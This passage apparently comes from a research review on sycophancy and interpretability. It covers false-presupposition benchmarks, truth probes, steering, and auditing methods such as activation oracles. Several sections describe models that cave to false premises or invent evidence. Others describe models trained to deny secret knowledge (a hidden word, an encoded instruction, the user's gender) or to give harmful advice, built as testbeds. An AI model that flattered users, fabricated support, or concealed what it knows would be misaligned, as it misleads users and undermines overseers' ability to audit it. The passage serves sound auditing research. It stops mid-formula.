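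Up to level 2, the presupposition similarly made all six models more likely to agree but hardly worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, it moved the threshold more than the belief. With reasoning, the average of the models' accuracy on true and on false claims fell by less than 1.5 points between levels 0 and 2. At level 4, some models got worse at telling true from false claims. For GPT-OSS, the average fell from 71% to 55%.

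The researchers also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. Usually it then made a small factual error while gathering evidence and built on that error until it reached a confident, wrong conclusion. In 43% of the replies, the model selected or misrepresented evidence to fit the claim. It invented evidence in about 12%, almost always in the writing tasks.

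### Checking every assumption before answering

An obvious remedy is to make the model look for false presuppositions before it answers. The usual method has three steps:

1. Extract the presuppositions. "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" presupposes that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother.
2. Check each one, from the model's own knowledge or against documents.
3. If any is false, correct it. Otherwise answer the question as usual.

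Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested how this affects answers to ordinary questions, whose presuppositions are true. They had a language model score each reply from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, 5 means a clear and correct objection. For an ordinary question, 5 means a normal answer and 1 means that the tested model objected to a falsehood the question didn't contain.

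The right balance depends on how often users presuppose something false. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), an early open-domain test of this kind, took its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter had false presuppositions. Some later tests contain nothing else. When Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots, they found false presuppositions in only about 13%. They therefore weighted the average scores on the two kinds of question, $V_F$ and $V_T$, accordingly:

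$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

The next table applies this formula to their results for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer, without access to documents.

| Method | False presupposition | Ordinary question | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |
| Extract, check, then answer | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
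| First ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |

Of the four methods, the one that caught the most false presuppositions also flagged nearly every ordinary question. It would look like the best method on a benchmark with only false-presupposition questions.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the checking step. When they gave Gemini the correct list of presuppositions, it rejected 93% of the false ones about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Web search did not help on the cancer questions, and with reasoning Gemini accepted even fewer of the true presuppositions. Some of these, such as a nephew's diagnosis, may have been impossible to verify. Gemini did better on synthetic questions like the one about Goethe. With web search, it rejected 94% of the false presuppositions in those questions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

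Even at those rates, the checker would often object to true presuppositions in ordinary use. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, and 130 of the presuppositions are false. The checker would catch about 122 of them but would also object to about 206 of the 870 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be wrong. Mistaken objections would be more likely for questions with several presuppositions, because rejecting any one of them triggers an objection. If a question has three true presuppositions and the checker's errors are independent, it would accept all three only 44% of the time (0.76³).

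A stricter checker misses fewer false presuppositions but challenges more true ones, so the best setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the cancer results, extracting and checking presuppositions gained 1.11 points on questions with false presuppositions and lost 1.13 on ordinary questions. If 13% of questions have false presuppositions, the method is worth using only if a point on those questions matters about seven times as much as a point on ordinary ones. That is conceivable in medicine, where a patient may refuse treatment because of a myth. The 13% is a rough estimate from 100 questions (the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%), and patients may have more false beliefs about their illness than chatbot users have about things in general.

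Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is best overall, but the tuned prompt did better on some measures. On the cancer questions, it matched direct answering overall and gave a perfect correction in 50% of cases, compared with 29% for direct answering. On the Reddit questions, it caught more false presuppositions but had a lower weighted score.

GPT-4o and Mistral leaned towards "yes" when Lachenmaier and colleagues questioned them directly, whereas most models that Wang and colleagues used as checkers leaned towards "false". A model that rejects almost every claim it checks will reject the false ones too, even if it has no knowledge of the subject. So an evaluator who uses the paired test to show that a model had knowledge it didn't use must also show that the model accepts the corresponding true claim.

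### Why do models go along with false premises?

Missing knowledge partly explains why models go along with false presuppositions, since GPT-4o did so most often when its direct answers about them were wrong. But it also often failed to challenge claims that it had correctly rejected six times out of six.

Perhaps the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it. A question about voters' resentment directs the model's attention to voters, so it may never recall the AfD's actual position. Reasoning gives a model more chance to recall what it knows, so if retrieval were the problem, reasoning should improve accuracy on both true and false claims. GPT-OSS's accuracy at level 2 did rise by about 15 points on both. Qwen 3 8B gained eight points on false claims but lost five on true ones, which looks more like general scepticism than better recall.

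Another explanation is that models follow the habits of cooperative conversation. People usually accept what a speaker takes for granted, and they avoid contradicting each other to spare embarrassment. *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) develops an explanation of this kind. Lachenmaier and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Mistral were much more accurate when the right answer was "yes" than when it was "no", which fits this explanation. But models that simply favored "yes" when unsure would show the same gap.

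Accepting what a user presupposes is often sensible, too. If 87% of questions contain no false presupposition, a model that knows nothing else about a claim will usually be right to accept it when a user takes it for granted. Most of Sathyanathan and colleagues' claims came from a game in which players tried to write misleading ones, and about half were false, so accepting those claims by default would be wrong about half the time. In either case, a model has no good reason to accept a claim that it would reject if asked about it directly.

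The model may also defer to the user in particular, which researchers call sycophancy. Sathyanathan and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants. However, the wording of their levels makes this hard to check, because "widely accepted" and "credible sources" appeal to other people's authority as well as the user's belief.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports that a model's response to a wrong answer can depend on who endorses it. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. The note attributed the answer either to "the verified source" or to the user, who claimed to be an expert. For GPT-5.4, the source's note raised the rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's note lowered it by 3.1. For GPT-OSS 20B, the source's note raised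 the rate by 79.3 points and the user's note raised it by 20.8. Qwen3.5 27B responded almost as strongly to the user as to the source, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly responded to either.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the two kinds of deference in the activations of open models. For each note, they calculated the average change it made to the activations and removed that change while the model answered. The table shows how much this changed how often models followed the wrong answer, in percentage points.

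| | Removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source's effect | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User's effect | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source's effect | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User's effect | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source's effect | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User's effect | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, removing the effect of either the user or the source mainly affected how much the model deferred to that speaker, so a model that has learned not to flatter users may still defer to a misleading source. The two effects are less separate in OLMo, where removing the source's effect reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user's effect did.

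These notes assert an answer openly, whereas a presupposition is taken for granted, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about accommodation. In a more closely related test, a user kept asserting a false premise over several turns. When Kumar and Chopra added the activation change they had derived from source endorsements, GPT-OSS first rejected the premise but later gave in during 91% of conversations, compared with 39% without the change. This was the largest effect among the settings they tried, and the increases in three of the other four models were too small to distinguish from chance. The result suggests that yielding to a source and yielding to a user rely partly on the same internal mechanisms, at least in some models.

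A more direct test of deference would change only the source of the false presupposition. The user could take the claim for granted, attribute it to a verified source, or pass on a stranger's question that contains it. If the model goes along with the claim when it comes from the user but corrects it when it comes from the stranger, it is probably deferring to the user. If it goes along with the claim equally often whatever the source, missing knowledge, poor retrieval or a general habit of cooperation would be a better explanation than deference.

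### Premises that are not in the question

In all these tests, the evaluator picks a claim they know to be true or false and writes it into the question. This method works for a question such as "How much aspirin should I give my six-year-old?" The question presupposes that aspirin is suitable for young children, and a good model should object because aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in them.

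The original painkiller question contains no false presupposition, because the assumption about age comes from the model. A model could therefore challenge every false premise in these benchmarks, accept every true one, and still recommend an adult dose for a child.

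## Can probes find beliefs in a model's activations?

Researchers can download an open-weight model, run it, and look in its activations for an unstated assumption, such as the one about the patient's age.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish children from adults. They could do this in four steps:

1. Write a few thousand questions about medicines that imply the patient's age without stating it, for example by mentioning a school nurse or a pension, and label each one "adult" or "child".
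2. Run the model on each question and record its activations at one layer. Researchers often use the last token, because attention has carried information there from the rest of the question.
3. Train a probe to predict the labels on most of the questions.
4. Test it on the remaining questions, ideally with different medicines and different clues to age.

A linear probe computes a probability p from the activations h:

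$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a single number. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −0.5. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

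If we treat each activation as a coordinate in a space with thousands of dimensions, w is a direction in that space. Moving the activations along w raises the probe's probability, and moving them at right angles to w doesn't change it. Researchers call such a direction a "direction for truth" or a "direction for confidence". They usually keep probes linear because a more powerful classifier could compute the answer itself, so its success would be weak evidence about the model.

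In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell applied the method to truth, using small neural networks as probes. They labelled about 6,000 statements on six subjects, such as cities and animals, as true or false. Probes trained on five subjects did fairly well on the sixth. But the labels came from people, so such a probe can also learn their mistakes, and nobody can label statements whose truth is unknown.

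### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method designed to work without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers run the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations each time. One version is true and the other false, but they also end in different words. To remove the effect of the words, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activations from each set of "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No".

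A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes that output.

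| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that training pushes the probe's output towards 0 or 1 even when the model is only 60% sure, so the output is not a degree of belief. The loss also stays the same if a well-trained probe swaps true and false throughout. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two labellings gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%.

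"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS, a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets. The averages leave out one model because it had trained on most of the data. CCS got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their preference for one option. A linear probe trained with labels got 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the available information.

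In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make wrong answers more likely. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They had hoped to find this kind of gap between a model's answers and its activations. But the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

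### Trouble with the word "not"

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed the four criteria for belief, tried both approaches on Llama 30B. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which again did well on new subjects. But when they trained six probes only on statements without negation and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five did worse than chance.

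This could happen if the probes had learned whether the words in a statement usually go together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, so such a probe would label both "The Earth orbits the sun" and its negation as true. Even with 550 labelled negations about companies added to the training data, the probes still performed poorly on negated scientific facts.

CCS was designed around negation but did no better. On pairs of simple statements and their negations, its probes reached a loss close to zero but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. They had found some feature other than truth that differed consistently between a statement and its negation.

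*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) made a more general objection. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) summarizes it, CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the words "Yes" and "No", and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, when it might be something else.

A probe can have a loss of zero without tracking what the model believes. Suppose each question mentions which answer the user favours. A probe that gives 1 to the user's answer and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, whether or not the user is right. A probe that tracks what most people believe would also have a loss of zero.

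The choice of layer matters, but probably not enough to explain the near-chance accuracy of Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes. Those probes used layers near the end of the model, and Burns and colleagues had found that middle layers sometimes worked best. But when Cacioli trained probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B's answers were right, the AUROC was 0.837 at the middle layer and still 0.805 at the last.

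Another reply is that models represent truth and negation separately. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) cites 2024 studies that found this. If so, a probe would need training examples that let it tell truth from negation.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested how consistent CCS probes are on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used pairs of statements such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". A probe should not give a high probability to both. Their contradiction index measures how far it accepts or rejects both together. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 after the first statement and 0.88 after the second, and the probabilities of "No" make up the rest, the index is

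$$0.85 \times 0.88 + 0.15 \times 0.12 \approx 0.77$$

With 0.92 and 0.14, it falls to about 0.20. Models trained to follow instructions were more consistent, and larger models separated the statements more accurately.

In some pairs, the two statements differed only by the word "not". As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that only detects an extra word should still separate these statements, but scores fell in the models that had done well, so their probes seem to respond to the meaning of "not". The objection from 2023 still applies, however, because every pair contrasted a harmful statement with a safe one, and the probes may have found harmfulness instead of truth.

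### Did the model work it out, or did the probe?

Suppose a probe can tell which of the patients are children. The model may have inferred their ages, or the probe may have done so from activations that only record words like "school". Even if the model made the inference, the dose may not depend on it. The activations may also represent what the user assumes about the patient rather than the model's own view.

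Games are useful for studying the first two possibilities because researchers control the hidden facts and know the best action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games. In the simplest, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B. The prompt lists the payoffs and all past moves, but not how likely the opponent is to choose each action. The other two games are a form of poker, where opponents' cards are hidden, and The Chameleon, where one player must blend in without knowing a secret word.

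Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to predict five hidden facts from activations at the last token before the model chose its action. They split 4,000 repeated games into 65% for training, 15% for choosing the layer and other settings, and 20% for testing. They also asked each model directly about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word, for which they could not train an ordinary probe.

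This comparison favours the probes because they learned from thousands of labelled games, while the models had no examples and had to answer without reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, nearly always wrote more accurate beliefs than the models that answered immediately. An inaccurate written belief may therefore mean only that the model needed more steps to report what it had inferred.

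To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, the researchers trained another linear predictor on the raw observations (the payoffs, the past moves and any strategies listed in the prompt). They ran this control on Llama in the repeated games. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is unsurprising because counting how often the opponent chose A gives a good estimate.

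On two harder targets, however, the predictor stayed at chance while the probe did clearly better. One was the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. The other was which of two described types the opponent belonged to. Both targets require combining the observations in ways that a linear formula cannot, so the model must have done some of that computation itself.

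A linear predictor is a fairly weak baseline, though, because even a network with random weights combines its inputs in nonlinear ways that a linear probe can sometimes exploit. Probing an untrained copy of Llama would show how much this matters. Probes on the early layers identified the opponent's type no better than chance, and only probes on later layers did better, which is some evidence that this effect isn't the whole explanation.

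### Does the model use the information?

A player who knows the opponent's strategy can calculate which action has the highest average payoff. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, whereas playing the best action according to the probe's estimate would have achieved about 97.5%. Sobotka and colleagues also report that following the probe would have earned a higher payoff than Llama's own play in about 95% of games. The 95% figure doesn't mean much by itself, because even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would earn a slightly lower payoff than one that always chose it. The gap between 34.4% and 97.5% is better evidence that Llama made poor use of the information.

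Part of the problem was Llama's preference for the letter A. When the best action was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but the probability was much lower when that action was labelled B. Llama still favoured A after the researchers swapped the labels.

Newer models may make better use of the information they have. Sobotka and colleagues could not probe GPT-5.4 mini, so they compared the actions it chose in games with the beliefs it wrote down. Following those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

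Poor play does not show that a model ignored the information completely. To test whether it had any effect, researchers can alter the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering. They add a multiple of the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The number α sets the strength and sign of the change. If the model relies on this direction, steering it towards "the opponent usually plays B" should have the same effect as facing such an opponent. Sobotka and colleagues therefore compared the steered model's action probabilities with a target, the model's probabilities when it faces that opponent. In the repeated games, steering brought the probabilities closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss was close to chance.

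The model's actions therefore depend on this information, but only weakly along the direction the probe found. A model may represent the opponent's strategy in several places, and a probe needs only one to make good predictions. Steering can fail because the model uses the others. It can also seem to succeed because a strong push disrupts the model in some unrelated way, so researchers should compare its effect with that of an equally strong push in a random direction.

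Sobotka and colleagues also found that Llama played well in a task where the probes found little sign of the expected belief. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, the model had to work out from two payoff tables how each type would play. The probes did worst here, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. The researchers suggest it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves. Someone who saw only Llama's decisions might have concluded that it knew the opponent's type.

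### Confidence before the model writes it

Models' activations also contain information about whether their answers are right. At every layer and token Cacioli tried, his probes had an AUROC of at least 0.619 and separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones better than its written confidence did.

Models seem to compute the confidence behind the written figure even when they aren't asked for it. Cacioli describes a second 2026 paper by Kumaran and other colleagues, *How Do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which found that models compute it automatically while producing the answer, store it in the activations at tokens next to the answer, and retrieve it when they write the number. Miao and Ungar (2026) report in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the evidence came from steering and from patching, which means copying activations from one run of a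 model into another to see how the output changes.

Miao and Ungar studied why the confidence a model writes differs from its accuracy. They measured how often each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solved a question in 50 attempts. One probe predicted this success rate from the activations, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rate in Qwen2.5-7B. Another probe predicted the confidence that the model wrote when asked only for a confidence score.

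They then compared the directions of the two probes, u and v, by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, close to what two random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. To check that the probes had not missed a shared direction, Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each property and compared the two sets. The average angle between them was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets.

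Directions at right angles can still carry related information. On a graph of people's height and weight, the axes are perpendicular, but taller people tend to be heavier. The result therefore shows that the model represents its chance of success and its written confidence differently, but the two may still be related.

The result also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar calculated each direction by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values, the similarity reached 0.26. It dropped as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence score and a solution. They think reasoning about the problem interferes with the confidence signal. But the prompt asked for the confidence score first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If they are right, the interference must come from the model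 preparing to reason.

Steering showed that one of these directions affects what models write. Adding a confidence direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average written confidence on maths problems from 45.3% to 85.8%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18.2%. Miao and Ungar then adjusted the steering strength for each question so the written confidence matched the success rate predicted by the first probe. This lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

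They conclude that the models have the knowledge needed for good calibration but fail to report it. The calibration results support this less than they seem to, because the method in effect replaces the model's number with the probe's. The probe learned from records of which questions the model had solved, so it may simply have learned to recognize hard questions. A predictor trained on the question text, like the one in the games study, would be a useful control.

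A model can also learn to write more of this information itself. Cacioli trained Gemma on 2,000 questions, each with a target confidence based on how many of ten attempts were right. The AUROC of its written confidence on new questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets between questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. However, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and nearly all the new confidence scores were either 5% or 95%. An earlier attempt failed because Cacioli left out the questions the model usually got wrong, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence.

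### Whose view does the probe read?

A probe trained on correct answers learns whatever in the activations best predicts the truth, which may differ from what the model believes. Sobotka and colleagues say that their "internal beliefs" are the most accurate information a linear probe can recover, and need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense. In their repeated games, the activations generally predicted the model's written belief better than they predicted the hidden fact.

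A probe trained on true labels can miss a model's mistaken assumptions. Suppose a user asking about a dose mentions a school nurse, and the model recommends an adult dose. A probe trained on patients' real ages may still classify the patient as a child. That would show that the model had information it did not use, but it would not reveal the assumption behind the dose. To look for that assumption, a researcher could label each question by whether the model gave an adult's or a child's dose, train a probe on those labels, and test whether steering along the probe's direction changes the dose when no age is given.

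The probe might still be detecting the user's view rather than the model's. Kumar and Chopra's experiments showed that a user's endorsement of an answer changes a model's activations in ways that affect what it writes. A researcher can distinguish the two views by using questions in which they conflict. For example, a user asking what dose of a medicine to give a nephew might call him "practically grown up" but also mention that he has just started primary school. If the probe returns "adult" but the model recommends a child's dose, the probe is probably tracking the user's description.

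Sobotka and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Schouten and colleagues which reports that "truth directions" are sensitive to context, so a probe that detects the model's view in one such test may detect something else in other conversations. As with the earlier tests, the researcher also has to think of testing for age beforehand, whereas tools that describe activations in words do not require choosing a property in advance.

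## Can auditors recover knowledge that a model does not volunteer?

If a tool reads "the patient is an adult" from a model's activations, an auditor usually can't tell whether the reading is right, because nobody knows what the model assumed. Researchers avoid this problem by training a fact or a disposition into a model, then checking an auditor's guess against what they trained in.

### Models trained to keep a secret

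Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- **Secret word.** Gemma 2 9B learned to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data, so the model had to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints.
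- **Encoded instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B received an ordinary question plus an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model followed the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but would not reveal what it was.
- **User's gender.** Gemma 2 9B learned from 500 questions on subjects such as health, with answers that always suited a woman (or, in another version, a man). When users asked whether it knew their gender, it replied that it had no information.

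The gender model is the closest to the painkiller example, because its assumption shapes advice that looks unremarkable.

The researchers first checked that the models had the knowledge. For example, when they told the secret-word model to give hints about any word, it kept giving hints about its secret word. All three families did about as well on such checks as the original models with the secret in the prompt.

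The auditor was a smaller language model that received one prompt, one reply and the type of secret to look for. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender. If the secret was an instruction, it had five, and GPT-4 rated how close the best guess came. A method helped if adding its output raised the auditor's success rate above the rate with the prompt and reply alone. Some prompts were ordinary requests, where the reply might reveal the secret. Others asked for the secret directly and mostly got refusals, which contain no clue.

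Some of the methods use only text. The researchers started the model's reply for it, had it write the user's side of the conversation, or showed it many examples of an assistant revealing secrets. Other methods read activations:

- The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last step to it, the one that turns activations into token probabilities. The auditor sees the most probable tokens.
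- A similar method lists the tokens whose own internal representations are closest to the activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few components, called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The auditor sees descriptions of the most informative ones.

To find informative features, the researchers scored each feature by multiplying its average strength on the prompt by the logarithm of one over the share of all text in which it is active. A feature with strength 2 that is active on 1% of text scores 2 × ln 100 ≈ 9.2, while one with strength 5 that is active on half of all text scores 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5.

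On ordinary requests, the logit lens and the autoencoders helped the auditor in most settings. The same methods applied to the original models, which had no secret, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The setting with the encoded instruction was a slight exception, because Llama could already decode some Base64.

On direct requests, the results differed by family:

| | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
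|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the reply, or writing the user's side | Weak | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Logit lens and autoencoders | Largely ineffective | Better than the baseline | Better than the baseline |

Neither showing examples of revealed secrets nor adding random noise to the activations helped much in any family. The secret word was hard to extract partly because training had suppressed that particular English word. The text methods succeeded more often when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

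Activation readings did worse on direct requests because a model can refuse without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations then. This suggests that an auditor looking for an assumption about age should read the activations while the model works out a dose, not while it answers a question about what it assumed.

### How an activation oracle works

The logit lens and the autoencoders return lists that somebody has to interpret. An activation oracle answers questions in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use one as follows:

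1. Run the subject model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, usually halfway through.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question, such as "What is the secret word?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
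4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If v is the recorded activation and h is the oracle's own, step 3 computes

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If h has length 10 and v has length 40, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Only the direction of v matters, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

The oracle starts as a copy of the subject's original model. Karvonen and colleagues then train it on about a million examples of three tasks. The first is to answer questions about the instructions an assistant was following, such as the tone it was told to use. The second is to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. The third is to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. All the training activations come from the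 original model, so the tests show whether the oracle's skill carries over to copies with planted knowledge.

On the models from the secret-knowledge study, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On the encoded instruction, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation method. The oracle matched or beat the best text method on two of the three families. The exception was presumably the encoded instruction, where text methods had done very well.

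The researchers also trained six models to give harmful advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version. Using the oracle's descriptions, an auditing program could typically name the subject of the harmful advice. This approach did about as well as a method that needed tuning for the task.

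### Did the oracle read the answer or guess it?

An oracle is a capable language model, so it can give a plausible answer that the subject's activations don't contain. For example, if the activations let the oracle reconstruct that the subject wrote "People wear it in rings", it can work out "gold" by itself, as a human reader could. Karvonen and colleagues take this worry from Li and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that such tools may merely recover the input text.

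In the painkiller example, the oracle could err in either direction. If the question mentions a school nurse, the oracle may recover those words and answer "a child", even though the subject model recommended an adult dose. If the question gives no clue to the patient's age, the oracle may answer "an adult" because it tends to assume an adult, as does the model it was copied from.

One control is to train the model on facts that the prompt gives no clue to. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes, such as a favourite food. They recorded activations from the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The open-weight oracles answered about 14% of such questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the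 information can't have come from the prompt. The subject models' own knowledge of the facts was also unreliable, since they answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

Another control, used by Cywiński and colleagues, has the oracle read the activations of a model that processes the same text but lacks the planted knowledge. If the oracle still gives the right answer, it is probably inferring the answer from the text. A researcher can also give the subject's activations to the oracle with its special training switched off, to see how much of the answer an ordinary copy of the model would give.

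### How much confidence does an oracle's answer deserve?

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong without indicating any uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways to assign confidence scores to the answers. The tests used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples per oracle and method. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples.

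Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer about the word "blue". When the researchers sampled 20 answers instead, the share that agreed was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. For free-text answers, this share was the best-calibrated measure of confidence, and five known secrets were enough to choose a good sampling temperature.

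In a forced choice, the researchers computed the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. This separated right answers from wrong ones even better, and it more than doubled accuracy for some oracles. The forced choice removes competition from generic answers such as "secret".

The rescaling also means that the oracle cannot reject the whole list. If it gives "moon" a probability of 2% and the other 19 candidates 0.5% combined, the forced choice gives "moon" a confidence of 80%, even though 97.5% of the probability was on other text. This is harmless when the secret is certain to be on the list, but an auditor looking for an unexamined assumption has no such list and must rely on free text. According to Torrielli and colleagues, Jakkli and others found that about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic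 to check.

### A concept that an oracle learns to ignore

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle gets worse when it trains on activations from the model it will examine. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy.

The effect was clearest for copies that gave helpful hints and were trained only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same one. Counting closely associated words as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. For copies that refused to discuss the secret word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

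A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the problem lay in how the oracle turned its activations into an answer. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in all the activations the oracle trained on but rarely helped with the training questions.

If that is right, oracles may miss a model's most general assumptions. An oracle is normally trained on activations from the model it examines. If nearly all the medical examples contain the assumption that patients are adults, the oracle could learn to disregard it, as it did the hidden word. Nobody has tested this on an assumption that a model acquired in ordinary training.

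Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even while the models were answering unrelated requests. But the training and test examples came from the same trained copies, so a probe could succeed by identifying the copy rather than the word.

### Words a model could say but does not

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for content that a model is in a position to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, now or later. For layer $\ell$, they compute

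$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

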